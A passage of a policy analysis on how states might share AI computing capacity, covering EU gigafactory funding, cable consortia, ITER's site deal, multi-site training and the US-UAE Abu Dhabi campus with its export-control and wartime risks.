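Canada is also building its own public AI supercomputer, in a programme worth 890 million Canadian dollars. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the country would be open to making the machine part of the European network. Since EuroHPC's own supercomputers have to be in the EU, the two sides would need another arrangement, such as exchanging computing hours.

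Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Politico that pooling compute was one of the most obvious near-term steps for middle powers in AI. He added that it would not end their dependence on the United States, where companies are building clusters that draw a gigawatt.

Canada had tried a looser arrangement before. In early 2024 it signed a memorandum of understanding on AI compute with Britain, in which the two governments undertook to explore ways of sharing capacity. The governments would still have had to choose a machine, set an amount of time and decide who selected the projects before a researcher in Toronto could use a British machine. It is unclear whether anyone ever received computing time under the memorandum. EuroHPC promises Canada no fixed amount either, but it has working machines, regular calls and reviewers, so a Canadian team at least knows where to apply.

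### Buying time from the AI gigafactories

The EU defines an AI gigafactory as a data centre large enough to develop very large AI models and run them for many users. A consortium, which may include companies, investors and public institutions, builds and operates the site, but public bodies will not own most of it. The EU and one or more states pay for part of the computing equipment or buy computing time in advance.

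The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC and the participating states will jointly buy computing time at the sites, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The tender has one lot for smaller projects and one for larger projects, with construction in two phases.

| | Projects | EU maximum per project, phase one | EU maximum per project, phase two | EU maximum for the lot |
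|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot one | Up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Lot two | Up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

The EU would therefore contribute at most €5 billion (4 × €500 million + 3 × €1 billion), of which only €1 billion (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million) falls in phase one. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, also put the money committed at about €1 billion. Matching national funds could bring the public total to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. The seven sites together would then cost about as much as OpenAI's site in Abilene.

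The gap between the phases matters because the first phase alone would not produce machines of the intended size. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* sets out the capacity requirements. In phase one, a lot-one project needs at least as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, and a lot-two project up to twice as many. In phase two, capacity must reach about three times today's level in lot one and at least four times in lot two. The Council estimates in the preamble of the 2026 amendment that the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times the processors of today's best AI factories. If phase two is not funded, Europe will have several more sites of roughly the present size.

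Under the regulation, the EU can pay up to 17% of the investment in computing equipment, and the states must at least match that. If both pay 17% and receive computing time in proportion, public bodies control 34% of the machine's time. The consortium pays the rest of the investment and all the running costs, and can use or sell the other 66%.

If the EU buys time instead, the amount it gets depends on the hourly price. Suppose a lot-one site has 24,000 chips and equipment worth €588 million, so that the EU's €100 million in phase one equals 17%. Under the proportional rule, the EU would get the use of 4,080 chips, or about 179 million chip-hours over five years. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, the same €100 million would buy only 50 million, because the hourly price has to cover electricity, staff and profit, which the consortium bears by itself under the proportional rule. The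 two methods would give the same result at a price of about 56 cents. However, a buyer of time avoids the risk of owning outdated chips.

The public side has some protection in either case. EuroHPC must reserve part of the EU's time for EU-funded research projects and give them scheduling priority. If EuroHPC owns equipment and later transfers it to the consortium, the consortium compensates EuroHPC for its remaining value with computing time.

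Eighteen of the EU's 27 members signed the joint procurement agreement, according to The Brussels Times. The other nine are Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia. They will have no national share under the agreement, but their researchers can apply for the EU's computing time. Canadians can also apply for it, according to Clubic.

The call closed on 12 November 2026. An informal round in 2025 drew 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries according to InfoCom, or 77 according to ITPro. These committed nobody to build anything, so they are a poor guide to the number of formal bids. Decisions should follow by early 2027, and construction should start that year. Each site is due to open within 18 months of signing its contract, which would put most openings in the second half of 2028 or later.

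The security rules are stricter than for the older supercomputers because private firms will be in charge. The company representing a consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. EuroHPC can exclude foreign participants that it considers a threat to the EU's security or autonomy, and suppliers must meet the same conditions. Companies from countries that have signed a cooperation agreement with the EU are in principle exempt. A committee of the public funders must also approve any access agreement with a foreign customer that might raise concerns about security or autonomy.

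The chips will still come from American companies, so the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia.

### Capacity as property: submarine cables

Telecommunications companies have long used the proportional rule for undersea cables, and have made the resulting shares tradable. Several firms sign a construction and maintenance agreement, pay for a cable together and receive capacity in proportion to their investment. Older agreements divided a cable into standard investment units, each carrying a fixed amount of capacity. On newer cables, a member may hold one or more pairs of optical fibres and install its own equipment at the ends. Members normally also share maintenance costs.

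A member of a cable consortium can lease out spare capacity or sell an indefeasible right of use, which lets the buyer use a set amount of capacity for a long period, often the rest of the cable's working life, without joining the consortium. This makes early investment less risky, because a firm can pay for more capacity than it needs today and sell some of it if demand is lower than expected.

Computing capacity is harder to trade in this way than cable capacity. A cable can last 25 years, and better equipment at its ends can increase the capacity of the same fibre. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a long-term right to 10% of a data centre is worth little unless the contract also provides for replacement chips and specifies who pays for them.

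Selling compute also raises more concerns than selling cable capacity, which buyers use to move data. A buyer with enough chip-hours can train a model that the other owners would not have allowed, or evade export controls on the chips themselves. A partnership that limited trading to its own members would avoid most of this danger and give a state with idle chips a reason to offer them to the others. But the market would be smaller, and if all the members wanted more computing time at once, none would be willing to sell.

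## How partners settle where a shared facility stands

Partners can divide a machine's hours in almost any proportion, but the building has to stand in one country, which gains benefits the others do not. Local firms win building work, local engineers learn to run the equipment, and the host's government controls the roads, the power line and, unless a treaty forbids it, entry to the building. Jobs matter less at a data centre than at a laboratory, because most of the workers leave when construction ends, but physical control matters more, because the host can stop every partner's work at once by cutting the power.

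The best-documented contest over a site concerned ITER, an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, can supply energy on Earth. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the EU, which takes part through its atomic energy community, Euratom.

### Cadarache against Rokkasho

The reactor had four candidate sites at first, according to ITER's own history of the decision, *28 June 2005* (2015). A Canadian group offered a site in Ontario in 2001. Spain proposed Vandellòs, France proposed Cadarache, near Marseille, and Japan proposed Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. In November 2003 the EU's research ministers chose Cadarache over Vandellòs and compensated Spain by basing there the agency that buys Europe's share of the reactor's parts. The Canadians withdrew a month later.

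That left two sites and six partners, since India had not yet joined. According to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005), China and Russia supported Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States supported Rokkasho. Counting the two candidate hosts, the partners were split three to three. Ministers met near Washington in December 2003 but failed to agree. They declared both sites excellent and asked for further evaluation, though this was unlikely to settle a dispute about who would get the benefits. *Fusion site expected to go to France* (2005) put the number of jobs at stake at up to 10,000.

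The deadlock lasted another 18 months. After talks in Vienna broke down in November 2004, EU governments authorised the European Commission to start work at Cadarache with as many partners as would join, and France suggested that it might double its contribution, according to TerraDaily. Japan protested. Europe could threaten to go ahead without Japan because it would be the largest funder anyway, but if Japan, South Korea and the United States had all stayed out, it would have had to replace about 30% of the construction money.

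Japan gave up its bid to host ITER. Yasuo Shimomura, who led the project's international team, told Physics Today that his country "really wants to promote ITER" and that more delay would have harmed fusion research as a whole.

### What Japan received for giving way

On 28 June 2005, in Moscow, the Parties to the ITER Negotiations (2005) declared that the reactor would be built at Cadarache, in France. They attached the European Union and Japan's *Joint Paper* (2005), which lists the duties and rewards of "the Host" and "the non-Host" without naming either. The paper is dated 5 May, almost eight weeks before the declaration assigned the roles. Leaving the roles unassigned gave each side a reason to make both acceptable, although by May both may have expected France to win.

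| | Euratom (host) | Japan (non-host) | Each other partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of construction cost | 50%, plus site preparation | 10% | 10% |
| Share of components supplied | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of staff | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Companion projects in Japan | €339 million | €339 million | May join the research |

The host also promised to back a qualified Japanese candidate for director-general and to hold many of the governing council's meetings in Japan. If the partners later built a demonstration power plant together, Europe would support Japan's bid to host it.

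Economists call such a transfer a side payment: one party compensates another for accepting a joint decision. Suppose that hosting is worth 10 units more than not hosting to Europe, and 8 units more to Japan. If the host hands over 4.5 units, Europe ends up with 5.5 as host and would have had 4.5 as non-host. Japan gets 4.5 as non-host and would have kept only 3.5 as host. Each prefers the role it has. If B is what hosting is worth to each side, any payment T has this effect when

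½ × B(Japan) ≤ T ≤ ½ × B(Europe)

which here means between 4 and 5 units. Real governments do not publish such valuations, and Japan, which feared delay, might have settled for less.

The contracts that Europe passed to Japan were worth about 10% of the construction cost, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). That is roughly €500 million on the 2001 estimate of €5.1 billion. Japan gained less than this because its companies had to make the parts, but they earned profits and experience. The companion projects gave Japan its own fusion machine, JT-60SA, which opened in late 2023 with European and Japanese funding, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026). ITER is not due to begin experiments until 2034.

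When India joined ITER in December 2005, the agreed shares added up to 110%, so the members reduced Euratom's share to 5/11 and everyone else's to 1/11. They kept the extra 10% as a reserve that the council could draw on by unanimous vote. France pays a fifth of Euratom's share, which is 1/11 of the total, as much as Japan or the United States pays.

The host, Euratom, also gave up some power. During construction it has three votes out of nine, and a decision that does not require unanimity needs six. Euratom needs three other members to win such a vote, and the other six can outvote it together. But they need its consent on anything concerning compliance with the host state's regulations, and French nuclear safety law applies on the site. Other members could leave after the agreement's first ten years, though they would still owe their construction contributions. The host can never leave,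 according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017). A clause barring the host from leaving would also suit partners who put chips in another state's data centre, although it could not physically stop the host from keeping them.

### What it cost to divide the parts

The members supply more than 80% of ITER's construction resources in kind, mostly as components, which the negotiators sorted into about 90 packages. Each member gets credit for a fixed value and must deliver its parts whatever they cost. This appeals to governments because most of the money goes to their own companies. It also means several countries make pieces that must fit to the millimetre. The reactor's vacuum vessel has nine steel sectors, four from South Korea and five from Europe. The last one reached the site only this autumn, and workers spent three years repairing the edges where welders will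 join the sectors, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

The arrangement also let ITER's central organisation change a component's design while the member making it paid for the change. By the end of 2015, overruns on Europe's parts exceeded €2 billion, according to the European Commission. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* quotes a 2013 outside review warning that the project "could drift out of control". In 2015 the members created a central fund to pay for design changes, so that the people who ordered them would face the cost. ITER also cut its deputy directors-general from seven, one for each member, to two.

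Estimates of ITER's cost rose everywhere. The estimate for Europe's share of construction rose from €2.7 billion in 2001 to €6.6 billion in 2010, in constant prices, according to the European Commission's *Status of the ITER Project* (2010). The estimate for the American share grew from $1.1 billion to $3.9 billion by 2013. *Fusion Energy* (2014), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes $544 million of that growth to delays, some in the international schedule and some caused by limits on American funding. Early plans had construction ending in 2016. Full operation is now due in 2039, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025).

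Nobody has worked out how much of this came from dividing the supply. In 2010 the Commission listed seven causes, including an immature design, rising prices for materials and the need to manage seven parties when the planners had expected three. The Congressional Research Service says that switching the reactor's inner wall from beryllium to tungsten will cost about $1 billion. A single owner might have had to make that change too.

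Partners in a data centre can avoid most of these problems if they contribute money and let one operator buy matching equipment. The host can also compensate the losing candidate with computing time, an option ITER did not have during its construction phase. A host that paid 50% of the cost and took 40% of the hours would hand over a tenth of the machine's capacity without complicating its construction.

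### A telescope in two countries

The Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope, also had two strong candidate sites. In 2012 its partner countries decided to build at both. South Africa will host 197 dishes, which receive higher radio frequencies, and Western Australia will host about 131,000 small antennas, which receive lower ones. The headquarters is in Britain.

The split costs money because each remote site needs its own roads, power supply, data links and staff. In 2015 the project postponed a further instrument planned for Australia to stay under a cost cap. But the split does little harm to the science. The two arrays observe different frequencies, and each combines signals only from its own antennas, so neither has to wait for data from the other continent.

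An AI cluster has no such natural dividing line. Two sites with 100,000 chips each can handle as many small jobs as one site with 200,000, but the largest training run will take at least twice as long unless the sites can work on it together.

### Training across several sites

Whether partners can split a shared facility between distant sites depends on how often the chips have to exchange results. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. A large model has perhaps 100 layers. If developers divide every layer between the sites, and each layer requires four exchanges, the 400 exchanges add about 2 seconds of travel time each time data passes through the model. Inside one building, the same exchanges take a small fraction of that time.

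It is much easier to give each site a complete copy of the model and different training data. The sites then need to exchange only the changes to the parameters, usually once per training step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits:

- over a link of 1 terabit per second: 16 seconds
- over a link of 10 terabits per second: 1.6 seconds

If a step takes 10 seconds, the slower link would more than double the length of the run, unless the sites could send data while they computed. They could also exchange updates less often. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site take hundreds of steps on its own before the sites merge their copies of the model. With one exchange every 500 steps, the slower link would add 16 seconds to every 5,000 seconds of computing, or 0.3%. But the copies drift apart between exchanges,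 which can make the final model slightly worse. Google researchers reported in 2025 that the method worked well on models with up to 10 billion parameters, but the largest models are probably more than a hundred times that size.

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that its new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometres apart, would train models together over fast, dedicated fibre links. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had also judged that a 10-gigawatt training run would be feasible across sites linked by thousands of kilometres of fibre. It still expects the largest runs to stay in single data centres for about two more years, apparently because of cost and inconvenience rather than physical limits.

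Reinforcement learning suits distant sites even better. A model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. The attempts are inference, so machines anywhere can run them and send the results to a central cluster. In 2025 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using computers that outside contributors ran around the world.

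Microsoft controls both of its sites, but two governments that wanted to train one model together would have to agree on chips, software and a timetable. Either could halt the run by cutting the link between their sites.

### What decides the site of an AI facility now

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that an early start is worth more to the owner than cheap power. The model covers twelve years of projected costs and revenue, plus the value of the business at the end of that period. It averages two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on its own gas turbines. The team then changed one condition at a time to see how much value the American site would lose.

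| Change | Loss in value of the US site |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate, compared with Finland's | $60 million |

The team estimates that a developer needs about 22 months to get from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries fall between two and three years. These figures are typical for places with helpful regulators, such as Texas, and count only from when a developer has its main permits and a confirmed source of power. They also exclude the roughly one year it takes to grow to full capacity.

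The ranking by value follows the timelines closely. The Emirates come first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, followed by Finland and Canada, with India fifth and Germany last. But a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and India would rise to second if it built a year faster.

Security can have as large an effect. The basic ranking excludes the recent war between the United States and Iran, so the team modelled it separately. With a six-month delay, more expensive shipping and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending, the Emirati site would be worth 1.7% less than the American one. If a longer war caused a year's delay and raised insurance to 1%, the gap would grow to 7.8% and the Emirati site would rank sixth.

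The model is less helpful on the cost of capital, because it assumes that a large technology company pays from its own cash flow. Location would matter more to a borrower, since lenders may charge several percentage points more where they fear war or expropriation. On a $4 billion loan, each additional point costs $40 million a year.

For partners choosing a site together, these results suggest how much a political compromise would cost. On a site worth $10 billion, the gap between the Emirates and the United States is about $350 million, which a group might well pay for a host it trusts more. Slow permits cost more. The same site would open about 18 months later in Germany than in the United States, and in the model a delay of that length costs the American site $877 million. These sums assume a commercial owner that can sell all its computing time. A public research machine would lose months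 of work instead of revenue, and its owners might accept a longer wait.

### Few sites or many

Partners who worry about losing access have good reason to spread their machines across several sites, as EuroHPC does among its host countries. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of being out of service in a given month, independently of the others. Using four sites instead of one cuts the chance of losing everything from 5% to 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. However, it raises the chance that at least one site is down from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

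Dispersal therefore protects inference, because when a site fails, the remaining sites can take over the most urgent requests. It can make a training run less reliable if the run needs all four sites at once. It also doesn't protect against a problem that affects every site, such as a refused export licence when all four depend on American chips.

Partners who want to monitor each other have reason to prefer one large site, where a small team could follow all the work. Each additional site needs its own inspectors, its own access agreement and someone to check what enters and leaves. But the host of a single site could seize everything at once, so the partner that fears the host most has the least reason to agree to one. Dividing the machines between rivals would give each something to lose, and one untried proposal for a joint AI project would place half of its data centres in the United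 States.

A group that wants both resilience and oversight could put its largest training runs in two or three closely monitored sites and spread inference more widely, with copies of important models at each site. If one of the main sites closed, the rest could carry on, although the biggest runs would take longer. The plan's weakness is that reinforcement learning lets developers do much of the computing for training on machines that appear from outside to be only serving users. Inspectors would therefore have to track the data that inference sites send back to the training sites, as well as the work inside the training sites.

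## Building abroad in exchange for a share

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest outside America. The Emirates provide the land, the electricity and much of the capital. The US government licenses the chip exports, and American companies are to run the data centres and sell computing services from them across the region. Saudi Arabia made a similar deal the same week. If the partners build what they announced, several gigawatts of AI capacity will be subject to Gulf law and used mainly by American firms.

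### The exchange of May 2025

The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on ten square miles, starting with 1 gigawatt. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 and its American partners would reserve the computing capacity for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". The announcement does not identify who approves these providers. The two governments also promised to strengthen know-your-customer checks, which establish who a client is before a provider sells it computing time.

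Lennart Heim, a compute researcher quoted in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

In return, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). They also promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, which is the transfer of chips or other US technology to people Washington has not approved. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China.

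The United States promised to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) says the two governments are to make investment by these funds more efficient, and it gave them 30 days to set up a working group to monitor the whole arrangement. The ministry's *UAE-US* (2025) mentions a planned fast track through the American committee that screens foreign investment for security risks.

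Matching 5 gigawatts in America would cost at least $250 billion, based on a Wall Street Journal estimate of $50 billion or more per gigawatt of AI capacity, cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI замразява мегасделка за дата център в Абу Даби*. But the promise's wording, "invest in", may allow the Emirates to count a site in which they own only a minority stake. And if the partners stop at 1 gigawatt on the Abu Dhabi campus, the Emirates would have to match only that much in America.

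The Emirates' much larger pledge, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, deserves more doubt. It would require $140 billion a year, but the White House put the Emirates' entire direct investment in the country at $35 billion in 2023. ChinaTalk treats the pledge as an aspiration.

Bloomberg reported that American companies would receive 80% of the chips and G42 20%, according to ChinaTalk. The governments' announcements do not specify a split between American and Emirati users. The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* puts the limit at 500,000 imported chips a year. If both press figures are right, American companies would receive up to 400,000 chips a year and G42 up to 100,000.

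### From 5 gigawatts to 200 megawatts

A week after the summit, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus. Its partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised 200 megawatts in 2026 and Emirati investment in its American sites. The Decoder reported that G42 pays for the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

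News reports often confuse the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster with the 5-gigawatt campus. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, calls Stargate a 5-gigawatt project and reports that its estimated cost has risen from the $20 billion range to more than $30 billion. Reuters gives the $30 billion figure for the 1-gigawatt cluster, which is more plausible because OpenAI's Abilene site alone costs $32 billion.

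G42 received its chip licence on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The licence allows it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list in its announcement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approval as a regulatory precedent for American cooperation on AI.

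At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the power capacity of the cluster's first stage. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a board with two of these chips, so if the licence covers 35,000 boards, the power needed doubles. American companies need their own licences for the machines they bring.

In June 2026, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article, said the first stage was expected to be finished in the third quarter. In October its 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were still only "almost finished", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Completing the rest would also strain the host, because the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*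 (2026).

OpenAI had not signed its lease by September either. It was to take about 20% of the campus, or 1 gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. This 20% is separate from G42's reported share of the chips.

### The Saudi version

Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). The pledge covers energy, defence, technology and minerals, so it is harder to compare with data-centre capacity than the Emirates' promise is.

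Humain, a new Saudi state-owned company, plans to build 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon's cloud division AWS. It received the same licence as G42, on the same day. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, a brief news digest, reports that Elon Musk's xAI will be the first customer of a roughly 500-megawatt site and that Humain's projects will use about 600,000 Nvidia chips. The licence covers less than 6% of that number.

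| | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus | 5 GW | No confirmed completion date, and the layout is under review |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Under construction |
| First stage of Stargate UAE | 200 MW during 2026 | Almost finished in October |
| OpenAI's lease | About 20% of the campus | Unsigned in September |
| G42's own chips | 100,000 a year, by press reports | Licence for 35,000 |
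| Humain | 1.9 GW by 2030 | Licence for 35,000 chips, with operating capacity unclear |

### Theft, smuggling and rented access

Anyone who copies a trained model's parameters, called its weights, can run the model without its developer. Before the Gulf deals, Yusuf Mahmood of the research institute RAND told Transformer, an AI news publication, that weights would be significantly harder for developers to protect abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, added that American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

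Defenders of the deals answer that American companies will run the machines. Their engineers can apply the same network security as at home, but they will have more trouble stopping a foreign intelligence service that recruits local staff. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) suggests deciding case by case which work may go to which country. Keeping training in America would protect unreleased models and the research behind them, but released models could still be stolen abroad, because a data centre that only serves users still needs a copy of the weights.

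Opinions differ most sharply on how easily someone could smuggle the chips out. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time of the deal, argued that an auditor could simply visit and count the racks, each of which is 8 feet tall and weighs two tons. ChinaTalk objected that a thief could remove the chips and leave dummies in the racks. An auditor would therefore have to open the racks and check serial numbers, preferably without warning, and the US government may not have enough staff to do this. A former American export-control official told ChinaTalk in 2022 that the Commerce Department had two people doing such inspections in China. Brookings notes that a smuggler could carry an H100 but would find it much harder to steal one of Cerebras's far larger processors.

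A Chinese company could also rent the chips where they stand, which ChinaTalk considers far more likely than smuggling. Pilz warned that a Gulf firm could even train a model itself and send the finished file to China. A rough calculation shows what is at stake, if a GB300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s in training:

- G42's licensed chips: 35,000 × 2.5 ≈ 88,000 H100 equivalents
- time to train a model the size of Grok 4 at peak speed: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (88,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days

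A single customer that rented all of G42's first batch for several months could therefore train a model of that size. Know-your-customer checks are the main defence, but a client can hide behind a front company. American operators have a strong reason to check carefully, because the US government can prosecute them. G42's share needs the closest monitoring, because Washington has less power over an Emirati company than over American ones.

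### Who would depend on whom

A host could use its ability to cut the power to gain influence. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry comes to rely on foreign sites, their hosts could exploit that reliance in a diplomatic dispute. The danger is small at 200 megawatts, but an 80% American share of a finished campus would be 4 gigawatts, or 13 to 20% of what Epoch AI expects all AI data centres in the United States to need by late 2027.

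Washington can respond by refusing licences for new chips, so a host that seized the machines would keep working hardware but lose its legal supply of spares and replacements. Small licences strengthen this threat because G42 has to apply again when it wants more than 35,000 chips. But losing supplies would take months or years to hurt the host, while a power cut stops the machines immediately.

Supporters of the sales also worry that blocking exports of American chips might push the Gulf states closer to China, as Transformer reported. ChinaTalk countered in 2025 that China had too few chips to fill the Gulf's orders, since every chip it exported would leave one fewer at home. That argument weakens as Chinese chip production grows.

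The other main argument for the sales is electricity. Transformer cited a forecast that AI data centres worldwide would need an extra 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also listed Gulf money as a benefit. But if American companies could have bought and powered every available chip at home, the deals mainly move capacity abroad.

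Later evidence suggests that the Gulf's advantage in electricity is modest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site in the Emirates opens only two months sooner after approval than one in the United States. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a planned 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. The site would have twice the planned capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus, although the lease does not guarantee that the developer can deliver the power on time.

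### What outsiders can check

Someone without access to the site can verify some of the conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Visible from outside | Requires access or records |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | Buildings, chillers and power equipment, from satellite images | Number of chips installed |
| American operators | Published leases and company announcements | Who holds the administrator accounts |
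| No diversion of chips | The maximum that G42 may buy | Whether the chips are still in the racks |
| Approved customers only | Very little | Customer records and logs of use |
| Safe model weights | Almost nothing | Security of the network, staff and building |
| Matching investment in America | New sites and some of their investors | How much capacity Emirati money paid for |

The Commerce Department can see more than the public because its licences require reports. It also plans to monitor compliance continuously. But the operators keep the records that would reveal remote use by a Chinese customer. An independent auditor would need both the published text of the requirements and the right to inspect those records.

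### What the 2026 war damaged

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities on 1 March, hitting two in the Emirates directly and striking close to another in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage.

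AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that customers can spread their work across zones. After one zone in Bahrain was damaged, AWS advised customers to move elsewhere. A second zone failed in April, and the whole region went offline. The damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", AWS said in an update quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

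In the Emirates, AWS listed 37 services as disrupted at the end of April and suspended billing, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved, some using backups. An AI developer could also restore a model's weights from a copy stored elsewhere, but would still need other chips to run the model.

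The effects beyond the buildings are less clear. AWS said its own equipment lost power, which does not show that the national grids failed. It blamed the outages on damage at its sites rather than broken cables. Cables are still a concern, and in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) the Emirates' cyber-security chief calls for protecting substations, cable routes and subsea links as well as data halls.

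The National reported that the war also stopped ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the entrance to the Gulf, for several weeks. Suppliers can fly chips in, but heavy equipment such as transformers normally travels by sea. The first stage of Stargate UAE was partly protected because G42 had ordered the equipment that takes longest to deliver before the war and received some of it, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. A longer closure would threaten the later stages more.

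### How owners and governments responded

In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. By September the Emirati authorities were revising their plans for the 5-gigawatt project, according to six people familiar with the matter, in a report carried by The Straits Times. The first stage would continue with added protection, and the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, rooms inside mountains.

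Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or what the changes would cost. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it was continually reviewing the project's details.

In March, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, backed the partnership, telling The National that recent events made the two countries' joint AI group even more meaningful. AWS is replacing damaged equipment in the Emirates but has not said when it will restore service. It has promised news on Bahrain in early 2027. Amazon and Microsoft are continuing with data centres in Saudi Arabia, according to Fakti.bg.

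The war's effect on OpenAI is harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed security fears for the delay to OpenAI's lease, but the lease had already gone unsigned for nine months when the war began. The company is still doing business in the Emirates. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and public services. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

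Spreading the campus across the Emirates would limit what one strike could destroy, but the sites could still fail together, because Iranian drones and missiles can reach all of them. Bahrain lost two zones within weeks. A backup in another region would protect users better, but it would give another host some control.

The partners also need to decide who loses computing time after an attack. Suppose a strike destroys half of a 100,000-chip site in which one party holds a 20% share. If the contract entitles that party to a percentage of capacity, its allocation falls from 20,000 chips to 10,000, and the other users' allocations also halve. If the contract entitles it to 20,000 chips, it keeps them all and the other users bear the whole loss.

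## What brings members in

A host can cut the power and an enemy can bomb the building, so a state needs a good reason to rely on a shared facility. It gains by joining if

B(in) − C − F > B(out)

B(in) is the value of membership to the state, C is its contribution, and F is the value it places on the freedom it gives up. B(out) is the value of its best alternative outside the group, minus the cost of that alternative. Economists call this a participation condition. C is the easiest part to measure. F might include the right to buy Chinese chips, train any model it likes or write its own AI laws, which governments seldom price. Outside the group, the state might build a smaller machine, rent time from a cloud company or use a free model released by someone else.

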